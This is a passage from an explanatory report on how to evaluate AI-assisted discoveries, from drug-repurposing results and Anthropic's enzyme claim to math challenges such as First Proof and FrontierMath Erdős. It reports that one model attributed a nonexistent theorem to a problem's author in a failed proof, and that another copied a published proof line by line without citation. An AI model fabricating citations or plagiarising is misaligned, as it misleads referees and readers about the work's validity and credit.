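The costs and durations below are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Stage | What it helps to rule out | Rough cost | Rough duration |
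|---|---|---|---|
| Computational signal | A chance pattern, if the analysis allows for every test tried | Hundreds to thousands of dollars | Hours to weeks |
| First assay with controls | No effect even in simple conditions | Thousands to tens of thousands | Weeks |
| Second assay on a different principle | A fault in the first measurement | Thousands to tens of thousands | Weeks to months |
| Mechanism | An effect that arises in some other way | Tens to hundreds of thousands | Months to years |
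| Animals or human tissue | A drug that fails to reach the organ, or harms others | Tens of thousands to over a million | Months to years |
| Independent replication | Mistakes and conditions peculiar to one laboratory | About the same as the original experiment | Weeks to years |
| Clinical trials | No benefit, or too much harm, in patients | Millions to hundreds of millions | Usually several years |

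The order of tests can vary. Replicating the first assay is cheap, so it makes sense to do that before animal studies. Researchers can also skip some safety tests for existing drugs, which is one reason AI systems so often propose new uses for them.

### Five drugs for liver fibrosis

Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs to treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to 1.4 million deaths from cirrhosis a year. According to Google DeepMind, he chose two drugs based on his reading and decades of experience, while Co-Scientist, an AI system that ranks its ideas in a tournament, chose three. All three of the system's choices act on the mechanisms that switch genes on and off.

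Peltz's team tested the drugs on small liver-like tissues grown from human stem cells and used a signalling protein to trigger scarring. Neither of his own picks helped. Two of Co-Scientist's picks blocked the scarring and promoted the regrowth of liver cells.

The result is stronger evidence about the two drugs than about who is better at choosing drugs. The five drugs form ten possible pairs, and Co-Scientist chose both drugs in three of them. Given that two of the five worked, a system with no skill would therefore have a 30 percent chance of having chosen both. If 40 percent of the system's picks generally worked and 10 percent of experts' picks did, a study would need about 32 drugs from each side for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. It would also need more than one expert.

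One of the successful drugs was vorinostat, a cancer treatment. Researchers had shown in 1999 that a drug of the same type suppressed scar-forming cells from rat livers, so the general idea was not new. Vorinostat can lower a patient's platelet count. Doctors may accept this side effect when treating cancer, but it is a bigger problem in a liver disease that could need years of treatment.

### Robin's candidate for macular degeneration

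In May 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, announced that its system Robin had found a candidate treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Certain cells at the back of the eye clear away debris shed by light-sensing cells. Robin proposed speeding up this clearance, suggested drugs to test and analysed the results, while people did the laboratory work.

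The best candidate was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe as eye drops for glaucoma. It made retinal cells in a dish take up more labelled particles. In another experiment, this type of drug raised the activity of ABCA1, a gene for a pump that moves fats out of cells.

FutureHouse said nobody had previously proposed ripasudil for the dry form of the disease. That may be true, but the claim is narrow, and Robin's idea looks like a sensible extension of earlier work. Ripasudil blocks enzymes called Rho kinases, which a 2015 study that included experiments on mice had linked to macular degeneration. A company had also begun testing another Rho kinase inhibitor in patients with the wet form, and biologists had long used such an inhibitor to help grow retinal cells.

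FutureHouse also described the candidate as "validated", but the team's experiments tested it only in cells. Showing that cells in a dish take up particles does not show that the drug would preserve someone's sight, and the drug would also have to reach the back of the eye in a high enough dose. The ABCA1 result suggests a possible mechanism. Disabling the gene and checking whether ripasudil still works would be a stronger test of it.

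### Rentosertib in patients

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, has gone much further. Insilico's software picked the enzyme TNIK as a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and helped design a molecule that blocks it. The company took about 18 months to get from the target to a molecule ready for formal safety studies. It published the results of a randomised trial in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, about six years after the project began.

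The trial assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, mainly to assess safety. About 83 percent of the patients on 60 milligrams once a day had at least one adverse event, compared with 71 percent on the placebo. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common side effects that made patients stop treatment.

The researchers also measured how much air patients could force out after a deep breath. The table gives the average change, with 95 percent ranges.

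| Group | Patients | Change in lung capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib, 60 mg once a day | 18 | +98.4 ml (10.9 to 185.9) |
| Placebo | 17 | −20.3 ml (−116.1 to 75.6) |

The difference is 118.7 ml. The two ranges extend about 87.5 and 95.9 ml either side of their averages, so the uncertainty in the difference is roughly √(87.5² + 95.9²), or 130 ml. The true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 250 ml. The headline figure also comes from the best of three schedules, and picking the best result tends to make a drug look better than it is. In its first announcement, in November 2024, Insilico put the placebo group's loss at 62.3 ml, so the apparent benefit shrank by about a quarter before publication.

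For comparison, nintedanib, an approved treatment for the same disease, reduced the loss of lung capacity by about 110 ml in its main trials, which followed 1,066 patients for a year. Rentosertib's result is promising enough to justify a trial of that kind, which is needed to establish whether rentosertib works.

### Anthropic's enzyme claim as a funnel

The discovery Anthropic claimed in September 2026 was at a much earlier stage. The company's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

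According to *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026), the technical report gives 949 agent sessions over 21.5 hours, while the usual summary gives 950 agents. The 3,500 "enzymes" in that summary were families of genes that might work alongside enzymes.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Groups of similar proteins in the database | 1.9 billion |
| Groups of possible reverse transcriptases | About 200,000 |
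| Families of possible partner genes scored | 3,564 |
| Reports filed for human review | 19 |
| Systems announced | 1 |

The rows count different things, so dividing one by another does not give a success rate. The most useful denominator is the 19 reports, and anyone assessing the system should ask what happened to the other 18.

The system is called ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases, and comes from "jumbo" phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of the reverse transcriptase, a partner gene, and an array of 3 to 21 copies of a stretch of DNA. The array looks similar to a CRISPR array, but ART lacks the genes that normally sit beside one.

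#### What the experiments showed

A DNA sequence alone cannot show that an array does anything. Anthropic's team therefore checked published data from 2022 on bacteria infected with a phage. Short RNAs from the array made up as much as 8 percent of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection, Constantin reports. The team also put the array into *E. coli* and again found small RNAs, according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*. These are two fairly different kinds of evidence that cells copy the array into RNA.

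At that point nobody had shown that the enzyme was active or that it used those RNAs. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told CNN that the results were very interesting but preliminary, and that they did not demonstrate gene editing. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called the work "genuinely intriguing" in Anthropic's own news release.

On 18 November, Omics! Omics!'s *Anyone, Anywhere Can Be An Experimental Biochemist* (2026) reported that Ginkgo Cloud Lab, a service that runs experiments for remote customers, had since found several of the predicted enzymes to be active on their matching arrays. The experiment would have cost $14,000 at catalogue prices. The blog's author works at Ginkgo, which sells the service, so an independent repeat would be valuable. The result makes the prediction about the enzymes much more credible, but it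 does not show what the system does for a virus or whether it could edit genes.

#### The Copenhagen group's claim

Mario Rodríguez Mestre says he first came across these enzymes in 2022. He and his colleagues at the University of Copenhagen nicknamed them "jumbotrons". Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, confirmed that the group had discussed the systems with him for years. The Irish Times reports that Rodríguez Mestre worked briefly as a consultant for ReNegade Therapeutics, which filed a patent in 2023 covering multiple reverse transcriptases, including his.

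It helps to split the claim into its parts.

| Part of the claim | Evidence by late November 2026 | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Jumbo phages carry these enzymes' genes | DNA sequences | Mestre's finding of 2022 and the 2023 patent filing |
| An array and a partner gene sit beside them | DNA sequences | Mestre says his group found this more than a year earlier |
| Cells turn the array into short RNAs | The 2022 infection data and a test in *E. coli* | Mestre says his group analysed the same infection data a year earlier |
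| The enzymes are active | Ginkgo's experiment | None reported |
| The system can edit genes | None | None reported |

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system. It considers the array and partner protein, which Mestre's group had not published, to be Claude's key contribution. But Shipman's account suggests that someone already knew about the system. If the search was independent, it seems fair to say that Claude found the system independently but was not the first to find it.

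Mestre had shared drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript with Claude. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them. Mestre says he cannot show that the company took his work. He thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

The public evidence cannot settle this. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that session transcripts show Claude noticing the repeats directly in the DNA. That is good evidence of how the agent found the array, but a model that had learned from Mestre's drafts might also be more likely to pick out such repeats. The company's scientists gave the agents five example enzymes but did not include the exact prompts in their report. Publishing the prompts would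 help outsiders judge how much direction the agents had.

Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, and said AI is good at grunt work when experts direct it. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London saw more of a change, because Claude had to use its own judgement about what was interesting.

#### A second search with more laboratory work

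In November Anthropic reported another search, for relatives of vaults in bacteria and viruses. Vaults are hollow protein shells whose purpose is unknown, and human cells contain thousands of them. Claude searched 15 billion predicted proteins and helped to choose 44 genes for testing. In *E. coli*, 15 of the genes yielded proteins that the team could purify, and 7 of those formed vault-like particles, according to *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026). Dir.bg's *Anthropic използва Claude, за да разкрие непозната структура на бактериален протеин* reports that electron microscopy confirmed the shapes of four.

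Seven successes out of 44 may understate how many predictions were right, since 29 of the proteins were never available to test. A protein that *E. coli* cannot make properly might still form vaults in its own species.

Edward Marcotte of the University of Texas told *Science* that earlier work had already pointed to such proteins in bacteria and phages, so the real advance was the experimental confirmation, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026). Claude also made mistakes, such as suggesting an additive that set the work back two weeks. Mestre complained again, because he had been using Claude to develop software for modelling how such proteins assemble. Anthropic denied that his work had influenced its analysis.

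### Synthetic data cannot confirm the hypothesis

AI models can also produce data that look like measurements, by filling in missing values, cleaning up noisy signals or generating artificial patients. Thomas Burger of Grenoble Alpes University argues in the journal *Patterns* that the risk depends on how researchers use the output, ScienceAlert reports. Testing a false idea in a real experiment wastes time and money, but a false measurement becomes part of the evidence.

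Suppose a study measures two proteins in 20 patients and finds a correlation of 0.3. Chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 20 percent of the time. A model trained on those patients then generates 180 artificial patients with the same correlation. An analyst who pools all 200 will get a p-value below 0.0001, although the artificial patients add no new measurements and would reproduce the original correlation even if it was a fluke.

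Data cleaning is harder to check because it starts with real measurements. Burger warns that a model may distort a signal while cleaning the data, and that researchers will have trouble noticing. It can also hide a real effect. AlphaFold 3, for example, sometimes predicts structure in parts of a protein that have no fixed shape, although users can spot these errors by their low confidence scores.

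Even fetching data can introduce errors. Laura Luebbert's team asked several AI agents to retrieve virus sequences from a public database, and even the strongest models were not consistently accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. Accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent when the team gave the agents a dedicated retrieval tool.

A checker should ask for the raw measurements and repeat the analysis without any changes the model made to them. It also helps to run samples with no real effect through the same process, for instance by randomly swapping the labels on treated and untreated cells. If an effect still appears, the process is creating it. The final test needs new measurements that the model neither generated nor altered. Synthetic data are useful for testing software and planning how many patients a study needs.

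### Robots and funded bench time

Automated laboratories help most with the first stages. BigHat Biosciences combined Claude with automated equipment to test about 1,010 antibody variants in ten weeks, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic wants to use Claude AI to help discover new lifesaving drugs*. Divergence Labs used Claude to generate about 35,000 molecular designs in a month. At BigHat's rate, testing them all would take more than six and a half years, so someone would still have to choose which to test.

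Adaptyv Bio, which tests protein designs for outside customers, says its robots run experiments many times faster and cheaper than people can, but Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that laboratory validation still takes weeks. Ginkgo's service accepts only certain standard experiments on proteins and RNA outside living cells, and Omics! Omics! complains that synthetic DNA is still too expensive and takes too long to arrive.

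Automation also needs a result that a machine can measure. *A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering* describes a system that improves enzymes without human intervention if the user supplies a starting protein and a way to score its performance. Such a system is suited to testing whether an enzyme works faster, but not to finding out what a viral enzyme is for. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London told CNN that robots are not close to doing the fiddly one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct.

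Paying for bench time in ordinary laboratories suits those tasks better. Google DeepMind has set up a laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London and funds independent scientists to test hypotheses that its agents helped to produce. It also suggests that public research bodies rent out bench space, which would help people who have a good hypothesis but no laboratory.

Faster first assays could lengthen the queue for later stages. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 candidates a year, finds 5 hits, and can afford animal studies for only 5 a year. A robot that tests 2,000 similar candidates a year would find about 100 hits, and 95 would have to wait. Funders could prevent some of this backlog by reserving part of each grant for a second assay and an independent repeat. They should also require laboratories to publish failed tests, especially when the company that built the AI system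 pays for the work and helps choose the hypotheses.

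## Designing challenge problems and blind competitions

Whoever claims a discovery has usually picked the question, and can decide afterwards which attempts to mention. In a challenge, the organisers fix the questions and the judging rules before anyone starts. Every question counts towards the score, so readers can see how many questions the successes came from. The organisers also recruit the judges, so entrants don't each have to find expert readers.

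*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) presents the usual claim about AI's ability as a template: some tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, solve some research problems in some fields at some success rate. The organisers of a challenge have to specify these details, most of which a company's announcement can leave out.

### Seven decisions for the organisers

First Proof, a series of tests run by research mathematicians, is a good guide to these decisions because its organisers changed most of their rules after the first round.

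For the February 2026 round of *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) chose ten questions from their own research that they had solved but not published. Most were lemmas from larger papers, with proofs of about five pages or less. A solved problem is known to be solvable and gives the judges an answer to compare submissions with. An open problem can produce a real discovery, but a low score on open problems may mean only that they are very hard.

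The answers also have to stay secret. The February organisers encrypted theirs, but they had already tried about 20 candidate questions on commercial models, whose makers kept the conversations for 3 to 30 days. For the June round, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, used only services that retained nothing. As a result, they could not try the problems in advance on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which they later tested.

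A long deadline can change what the score measures. In February everyone had the questions for just over a week, and OpenAI's model was still in training. It solved two problems at first and, by the company's estimate, at least three more as training went on. From June, the organisers gave each system 24 hours.

A compute budget matters because entrants can often get a better score by spending more on compute. First Proof publishes each system's costs but sets no spending limit, so readers have to compare costs themselves. A fixed limit makes scores easier to compare but doesn't show what a system could do with more money.

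Rules on human help should cover choosing between answers as well as supplying ideas. If an expert picks the best of ten attempts, the score partly measures the expert's judgment. First Proof now avoids this problem by running every system itself, with no human input after the start.

The organisers gave each June entry a random animal name and sent it to two or three specialist referees. The hardest decision was how to distinguish minor gaps from serious ones. Referees were to call a gap minor only if they were so confident a knowledgeable mathematician could fix it that they would not need to see the correction.

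Finally, the organisers have to decide what to publish. First Proof releases the failed answers, referee reports and logs along with the successes, which lets other researchers study the mistakes. Nie and colleagues, for example, tested their automated reviewer on solutions to First Proof problems.

### The disputed scores of February

The February organisers did not grade the entries, and mathematicians discussed them on a public forum instead. Each company therefore reported its own score.

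*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agent solved six of the ten problems without human help. The team ran two versions of Aletheia, built on different base models, and both answered the same six problems and returned nothing on the other four. One version got four right and the other five, so someone who received only one version's answers would have had one or two bad proofs among the six. The score of six comes from taking the better answer to each problem, which the team admits it chose using its own expertise.

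The experts Google DeepMind consulted, some partly affiliated with Google, agreed on every preferred answer except the one to Problem 8, which five of seven accepted. They agreed about the mathematics in that answer but disagreed about whether a proof with some sketchy steps met the team's standard of "publishable after minor revisions". Google DeepMind calls a score of six the best result of the round, but no independent panel compared the entries.

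OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) says that at least five have a high chance of being correct, and that the company no longer believes its proof of Problem 2. OpenAI staff had sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand proofs after experts commented, and picked the best of a few attempts. *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, a blog post by Silicon Reckoner, calls this strictly against the rules. The organisers had barred human input of "any mathematical idea or content", so suggesting a strategy seems to break the rules. It is less clear whether choosing between finished answers does, and DeepMind's team read the rules as allowing it.

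Only three problems appear on both companies' lists, so together they claimed eight of the ten. Readers can infer little from a single score of five or six about which problems a different system could solve.

### The graded rounds

The organisers tested four systems in June and five in October. Some entries were single models, and others were harnesses, programs that call existing models many times and combine the results. The table shows how many answers the referees judged correct or in need of only minor repairs.

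| System | June 2026 (of 10) | October 2026 (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus | 6 | 9 |
| OpenAI's model alone (ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, then GPT-6 Astra) | 5 | 7 |
| UCLA Moonshot, a harness | 5 | Not tested |
| Princeton Momus, a harness | 1 | Not tested |
| MerLean, a harness | Not tested | 4 |
| Siege, Anthropic's harness for Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 3 |
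| Humanize, a harness for the open-weight model Kimi K3 | Not tested | 0 |

The extra calls are expensive. On the nine June problems that ProofCouncil answered, it solved six at about $350 per problem, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved four at about $12 per problem, according to *ProofCouncil* (2026). In October the totals were $1,888 and $36. A harness also doesn't always help. MerLean, which used GPT-6 Astra as one of its two models, solved fewer problems than Astra did alone.

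First Proof (2026) says that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems in October than in June. For ProofCouncil, the June report shows six passes and one problem lost to a technical failure at OpenAI, so the increase is two only if the lost problem counts as solved. The October problems were also new, allowed longer human proofs and were marked under a different scheme. Ten problems are too few to measure a system precisely, since a score of 7 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate from about 35 to 93 percent.

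The new marking scheme ran from −1 to 1, to discourage wrong answers. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, answering raises a system's score on average only when it has more than a 50 percent chance of being right. Siege declined five problems and got three of the other five right, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). An expert who has to read every answer may prefer such a system to one that solves four problems and also submits six bad proofs.

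#### What the referees found

The June contributors had to write down in advance how new and difficult their problems were, which stops anyone deciding afterwards that a solved problem must have been easy. Richard Schwartz of Brown University contributed a variant of a theorem about paper Möbius bands that he had recently published. He predicted that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the variant fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his proof. One system copied parts of the proof line by line, including the labels, without citing him.

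ProofCouncil's success on Problem 5, about a randomly disturbed heat equation, was more impressive. The problem's contributors had needed four to five weeks to solve it. ProofCouncil found a different proof, which established a somewhat stronger intermediate result, and all three referees called the proof essentially flawless.

The failed proofs often covered routine steps in great detail and rushed through the hardest one. On Problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to a paper by the problem's author that contains no such theorem. Someone reading an unsolicited proof should therefore look up the citation behind its most important step early on.

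Anyone can try the problems after a round ends, but those scores may not be comparable with those from the round. *Continual Graph Memory* tested its own system on the October set and used a language model to compare the results with the published answers. That model did not review the proofs, so a right answer with a wrong proof could have passed.

### FrontierMath Erdős

First Proof uses problems that people have already solved. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, released a set of unsolved problems in September 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, picked 68 of 652 open problems for the set, choosing conjectures that he considered difficult and significant (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*).

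A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. It has no internet access but can use an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. It gets one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. The program Comparator then checks that the proof matches the original statement, so the test needs no referees.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, one for $218 and the other for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra's run cost roughly $20,000.

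Epoch also made less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the conjectures, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

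#### Why both scores are needed

The official score of two out of 68, about 3 percent, estimates how often Astra would solve a problem of this kind given one attempt and $300. The score of five shows that Astra can solve some problems that the official run missed, but it doesn't show how often a single attempt would succeed, because Epoch tried some problems more times than others.

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in every extra attempt, so its two official successes were not due to luck. Every success on the other three problems cost more than $300, so the official limit would have stopped those attempts before they succeeded.

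Epoch had to pay for the failures as well as the successes. Dividing the total by the number of problems solved gives about $10,000 each in the official run and $44,000 each over all attempts. If a company published only the five solutions and their individual costs, its figures would be accurate, but readers might conclude that a solution costs a few hundred dollars, which is too low by a factor of about 100.

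The official score probably understates Astra's mathematical ability, because a system may find a proof and run out of money while formalising it. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem, on unit distances, took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean. The score's denominator also includes three separate conjectures about one famous question, which asks how many colours it takes to colour the plane so that points one unit apart always differ. Finding that number would settle all three.

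Scores of this kind quickly become outdated. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many through OpenAI's release that month, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Published solutions may enter the training data of later models. Epoch's remedy is to compare those models only on problems that were still open when their training data ended.

### Blind prediction in the laboratory sciences

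Biologists have run blind competitions for much longer. The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, or CASP, began in 1994 and takes place every two years. Laboratories that have worked out a protein's shape, or are about to, give the organisers its amino acid sequence before they publish the structure. Entrants predict the shape from the sequence. Automated servers usually have three days and human teams about three weeks. Independent assessors then compare each prediction with the measured structure, without knowing who submitted it.

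The main score, GDT, measures how many of a protein's building blocks are close to their true positions. Suppose a prediction places 40 percent of them within 1 ångström, 70 percent within 2, 90 percent within 4 and all of them within 8. Its score is the average of those four percentages, 75. This partial credit lets organisers measure progress long before anyone gets a structure completely right.

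On the hardest proteins, the best team's median score rose from about 40 in 2016 to nearly 60 in 2018 and 87 in 2020. DeepMind's AlphaFold achieved the last two scores. The 2020 score surprised some organisers so much that they wondered whether the team had cheated. To check, Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, supplied a protein whose structure could not have been leaked because his own group had failed to determine it for ten years and no one else knew it. Using AlphaFold's prediction, his group interpreted its old X-ray data in about half an hour.

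In CASP16 in 2024, the most recent fully assessed round, the best methods predicted the structures of most single proteins well. RNA molecules without a known relative and some complexes, such as antibodies attached to their targets, remained difficult. The organisers had added categories like these as the original task became too easy to separate the leading teams.

CASP's judging is relatively cheap because other laboratories have already paid for the experiments. CACHE, a competition in finding starting points for drugs, has to pay for its own. The organisers name a protein, and each team picks up to about 100 compounds that it predicts will stick to it. The organisers buy the compounds and test them all in the same way. Teams with apparent hits then choose related compounds for a second round, which helps to rule out false positives. The organisers publish all the results, including the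 failures.

| CACHE round | Target | Compounds tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A part of LRRK2, a protein linked to Parkinson's disease | 1,955 | 73 (3.7%) bound at first; 7 chemical families held up in two different assays |
| 2 | An enzyme that the COVID-19 virus needs to copy itself | 1,957 | 0.7% confirmed to bind |

Twenty-three teams took part in each of these rounds. Most of the confirmed hits in the first round bound only weakly, and methods that used machine learning did about as well as exhaustive conventional searches. In the third round, more than 85 percent of the chosen molecules were chemically new, but the best hits resembled known compounds. Later rounds have targeted other proteins, including a brain receptor involved in appetite.

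These hit rates are much lower than a developer might report after choosing its own target, because the first target had no known binding compounds. They also don't measure how many good compounds every team missed, because CACHE tests only the compounds that teams picked, whereas CASP can score a prediction against the complete answer.

### Public lists of open problems

A public list of problems works like a challenge with no deadline. Bloom's website listed 1,217 Erdős problems in September 2026. It gives people one place to find the exact statement, report earlier work and discuss a proposed solution. This saves a lot of duplicated effort if people remember that the site's "open" label can be out of date. OpenAI's staff forgot this in October 2025.

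Terence Tao and others also keep a public record of what AI has contributed to these problems. It separates new solutions from literature searches and formalisations, which announcements often blur together. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes the result as the first recognised case of an AI system autonomously solving an Erdős problem for which nobody had found an earlier solution. Such a record still can't be used to calculate a reliable success rate, because people rarely report failed attempts.

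Lists also direct effort towards problems that are easy to state. Anyone can paste a two-line question about whole numbers into a chatbot, and many Erdős problems already have a Lean version. A question that needs 20 pages of definitions attracts far fewer attempts, even if a whole field is waiting for the answer. Epoch points out that many Erdős problems had received little attention and proved easy with modest effort. Bloom's selection of 68 is about a tenth of those still open. He estimated that by August 2026 AI had solved only three to five problems of similar quality, although it had solved many more Erdős problems in total.

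One remedy is to rate problems before anybody solves them. In another Epoch set, FrontierMath: Open Problems, mathematicians place each problem in a tier of significance (Epoch AI, *About FrontierMath*, 2026). The first problem AI solved came from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, and Brian had rated it only "Moderately Interesting". He had predicted that a solution would be publishable in a standard specialist journal, and after seeing the AI's solution he planned to write it up (Epoch AI, *First AI solution on FrontierMath*).

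Each problem in this set comes with a program that checks proposed solutions, and a mathematician confirms any success. The programs make judging quick, but the set excludes important questions whose answers no program can check. Epoch AI sells access to the programs, and OpenAI was the only buyer when Epoch described the arrangement. A buyer can test thousands of attempts in private and announce one success, so Epoch should require buyers to report how many attempts they made.

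Even a well-rated list of problems leaves out some of the most valuable work. The First Proof organisers say that much of mathematical research is finding the right question and inventing the concepts needed to answer it, and that they have no concrete proposal for testing either.

### From a score to the next claim

In the autumn of 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 70 percent of First Proof's October problems and 3 percent of the FrontierMath Erdős set. Both scores are sound. How often the system is right depends on the problems, the budget and the form of proof required.

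A system's success rate on similar problems is the base rate for its next claims. Suppose the system always returns a proof, and an automated reviewer passes all the right proofs and catches 90 percent of the wrong ones. The developer announces every proof that passes. If the system can solve 70 percent of the problems, 96 percent of the announced proofs will be right, but if it can solve only 3 percent of the problems, only 24 percent of the announced proofs will be right.

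OpenAI's own figures vary in a similar way. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that 372 results from about 4,000 problems, or about 9 percent, is far below the 45 percent rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement. They add that the company claims full solutions for only 63 percent of the 372, which would be about 6 percent of the problems posed.

A checker can use a challenge score as the starting probability in the priority formula, but should take it from the challenge that most resembles the new claim. First Proof's June and October scores are a reasonable guide to short lemmas in established fields. They may be slightly too low for routine lemmas, because the organisers chose problems for June that several strong models had failed to solve in 30 minutes. For a famous open problem, the Erdős score is a better guide. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) describes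 a third kind of test, which uses conjectures sampled at random from recent papers. This test should suit claims about ordinary open questions, because nobody picked the problems for their fame or for how well they suit AI.

The starting probability should be lower if the developer chose the question after seeing the result, or if people helped in ways that the challenge did not allow. It is also less reliable if the model has changed since the test. Sometimes there is no applicable score. For example, First Proof tests only publicly available models, so outsiders had no independent First Proof score to help them judge the 722 manuscripts when OpenAI released them, because they came from a model that was not public.

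## Using prizes and bounties to direct expert effort

Funders can use a prize to show researchers which problems matter, pay whoever solves them, and pay experts to check the answers. The first two uses bring in more answers, so judges have more work unless the funder also pays for checking.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a mathematical question attracts 40 proposed answers a year and an expert needs 5 hours to judge each one, or 200 hours in total. A foundation then offers $10,000 for a solution, and people use AI systems to send in 2,000 answers. Judging them all would take 10,000 hours, a year's work for about six people. At $100 an hour, it would cost $1 million, a hundred times the prize. An automated reviewer that rejected 90 percent of the answers would reduce the cost to $100,000, still ten times the prize.

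### The Clay Millennium Prizes

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offered $1 million for the solution to each of seven famous problems. The list still directs effort. In September 2026 OpenAI set its agents to work on every Millennium problem that was still open, although it does not intend to claim the money for its Navier–Stokes result, according to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*

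The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) contains the current rules, adopted in 2018. The table shows how they apply to OpenAI's proof.

| Requirement | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof |
|---|---|
| A complete answer to the official problem | OpenAI claims to have proved statements C and D; either would be enough |
| Publication in a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute | OpenAI's own release does not count |
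| At least two years since that publication | September 2028 at the very earliest |
| General acceptance among mathematicians | Early opinion is favourable |
| A report from a committee of at least three people, including two experts in the area | Comes after all the other steps |

The official Navier-Stokes problem asks for a proof of only one of four statements, and the prize rules accept an answer in either direction. But IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* repeats a claim that the proof addresses two of the four statements "required", which makes it sound half finished.

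To judge general acceptance, the institute can consider how many independent papers, conferences and awards discuss or recognise the solution. It can relax the conditions on the journal if experts advise that a published solution is probably correct, but the rules contain no similar exception to the two-year wait.

A computer can check the proof in hours, but the two-year wait for confirmation also gives people time to raise disputes about credit and to study the written argument, which differs from the Lean version. On 11 September the Clay Mathematics Institute stated that the problem had "apparently been settled" and described its process as "deliberately unhurried".

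The institute avoids a flood of entries by refusing direct submissions. Authors have to submit to a journal instead, where referees are usually unpaid, and the prize rules provide no money for refereeing. This works for seven famous problems because a plausible solution would be, in the words of the rules, "effectively unmissable". A foundation that offered prizes for 700 minor problems could not expect other people to find and check the solutions.

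#### Who could receive the money

On 23 November 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* page still listed the 2018 version of the rules, which does not mention AI. The rules allow the institute to give a prize to one person, divide it among several solvers or their heirs, or give no prize. An AI system is not a legal person, but a company might qualify. The eligibility rule excludes "disqualified persons", a term from US tax law that covers some companies as well as individuals, so "person" may not be limited to human beings. The institute has sole authority to interpret or change the rules.

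Nobody has to claim the prize, so the institute can start an evaluation even though OpenAI has decided not to claim it. The winner can then refuse the prize, as Grigori Perelman did in 2010 after proving the Poincaré conjecture.

The institute also has to consider whether a solution depends crucially on insights that other people had already published. It can mention those people in the prize citation or include them in the award. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose earlier work influenced Tristan Buckmaster, might qualify if OpenAI's proof also relies on their ideas. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge would have a weaker case under this rule, because their drafts were unpublished when OpenAI's agents began work. The rules don't make clear whether earlier contributors could receive the whole prize if the solver declined it.

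If the institute cannot decide who deserves the credit, it can withhold the prize. It can reconsider when new information emerges, but only after another two years. It does not have to explain its decision, and its deliberations normally stay confidential for 50 years. Outsiders might therefore learn very little from even a careful investigation of the Navier–Stokes dispute.

### curl's bug bounty

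A bug bounty, almost the opposite of a Millennium Prize, offers money to anyone who reports a security flaw in a software project. The project's own developers judge each report, and a chatbot can now write a plausible one in minutes.

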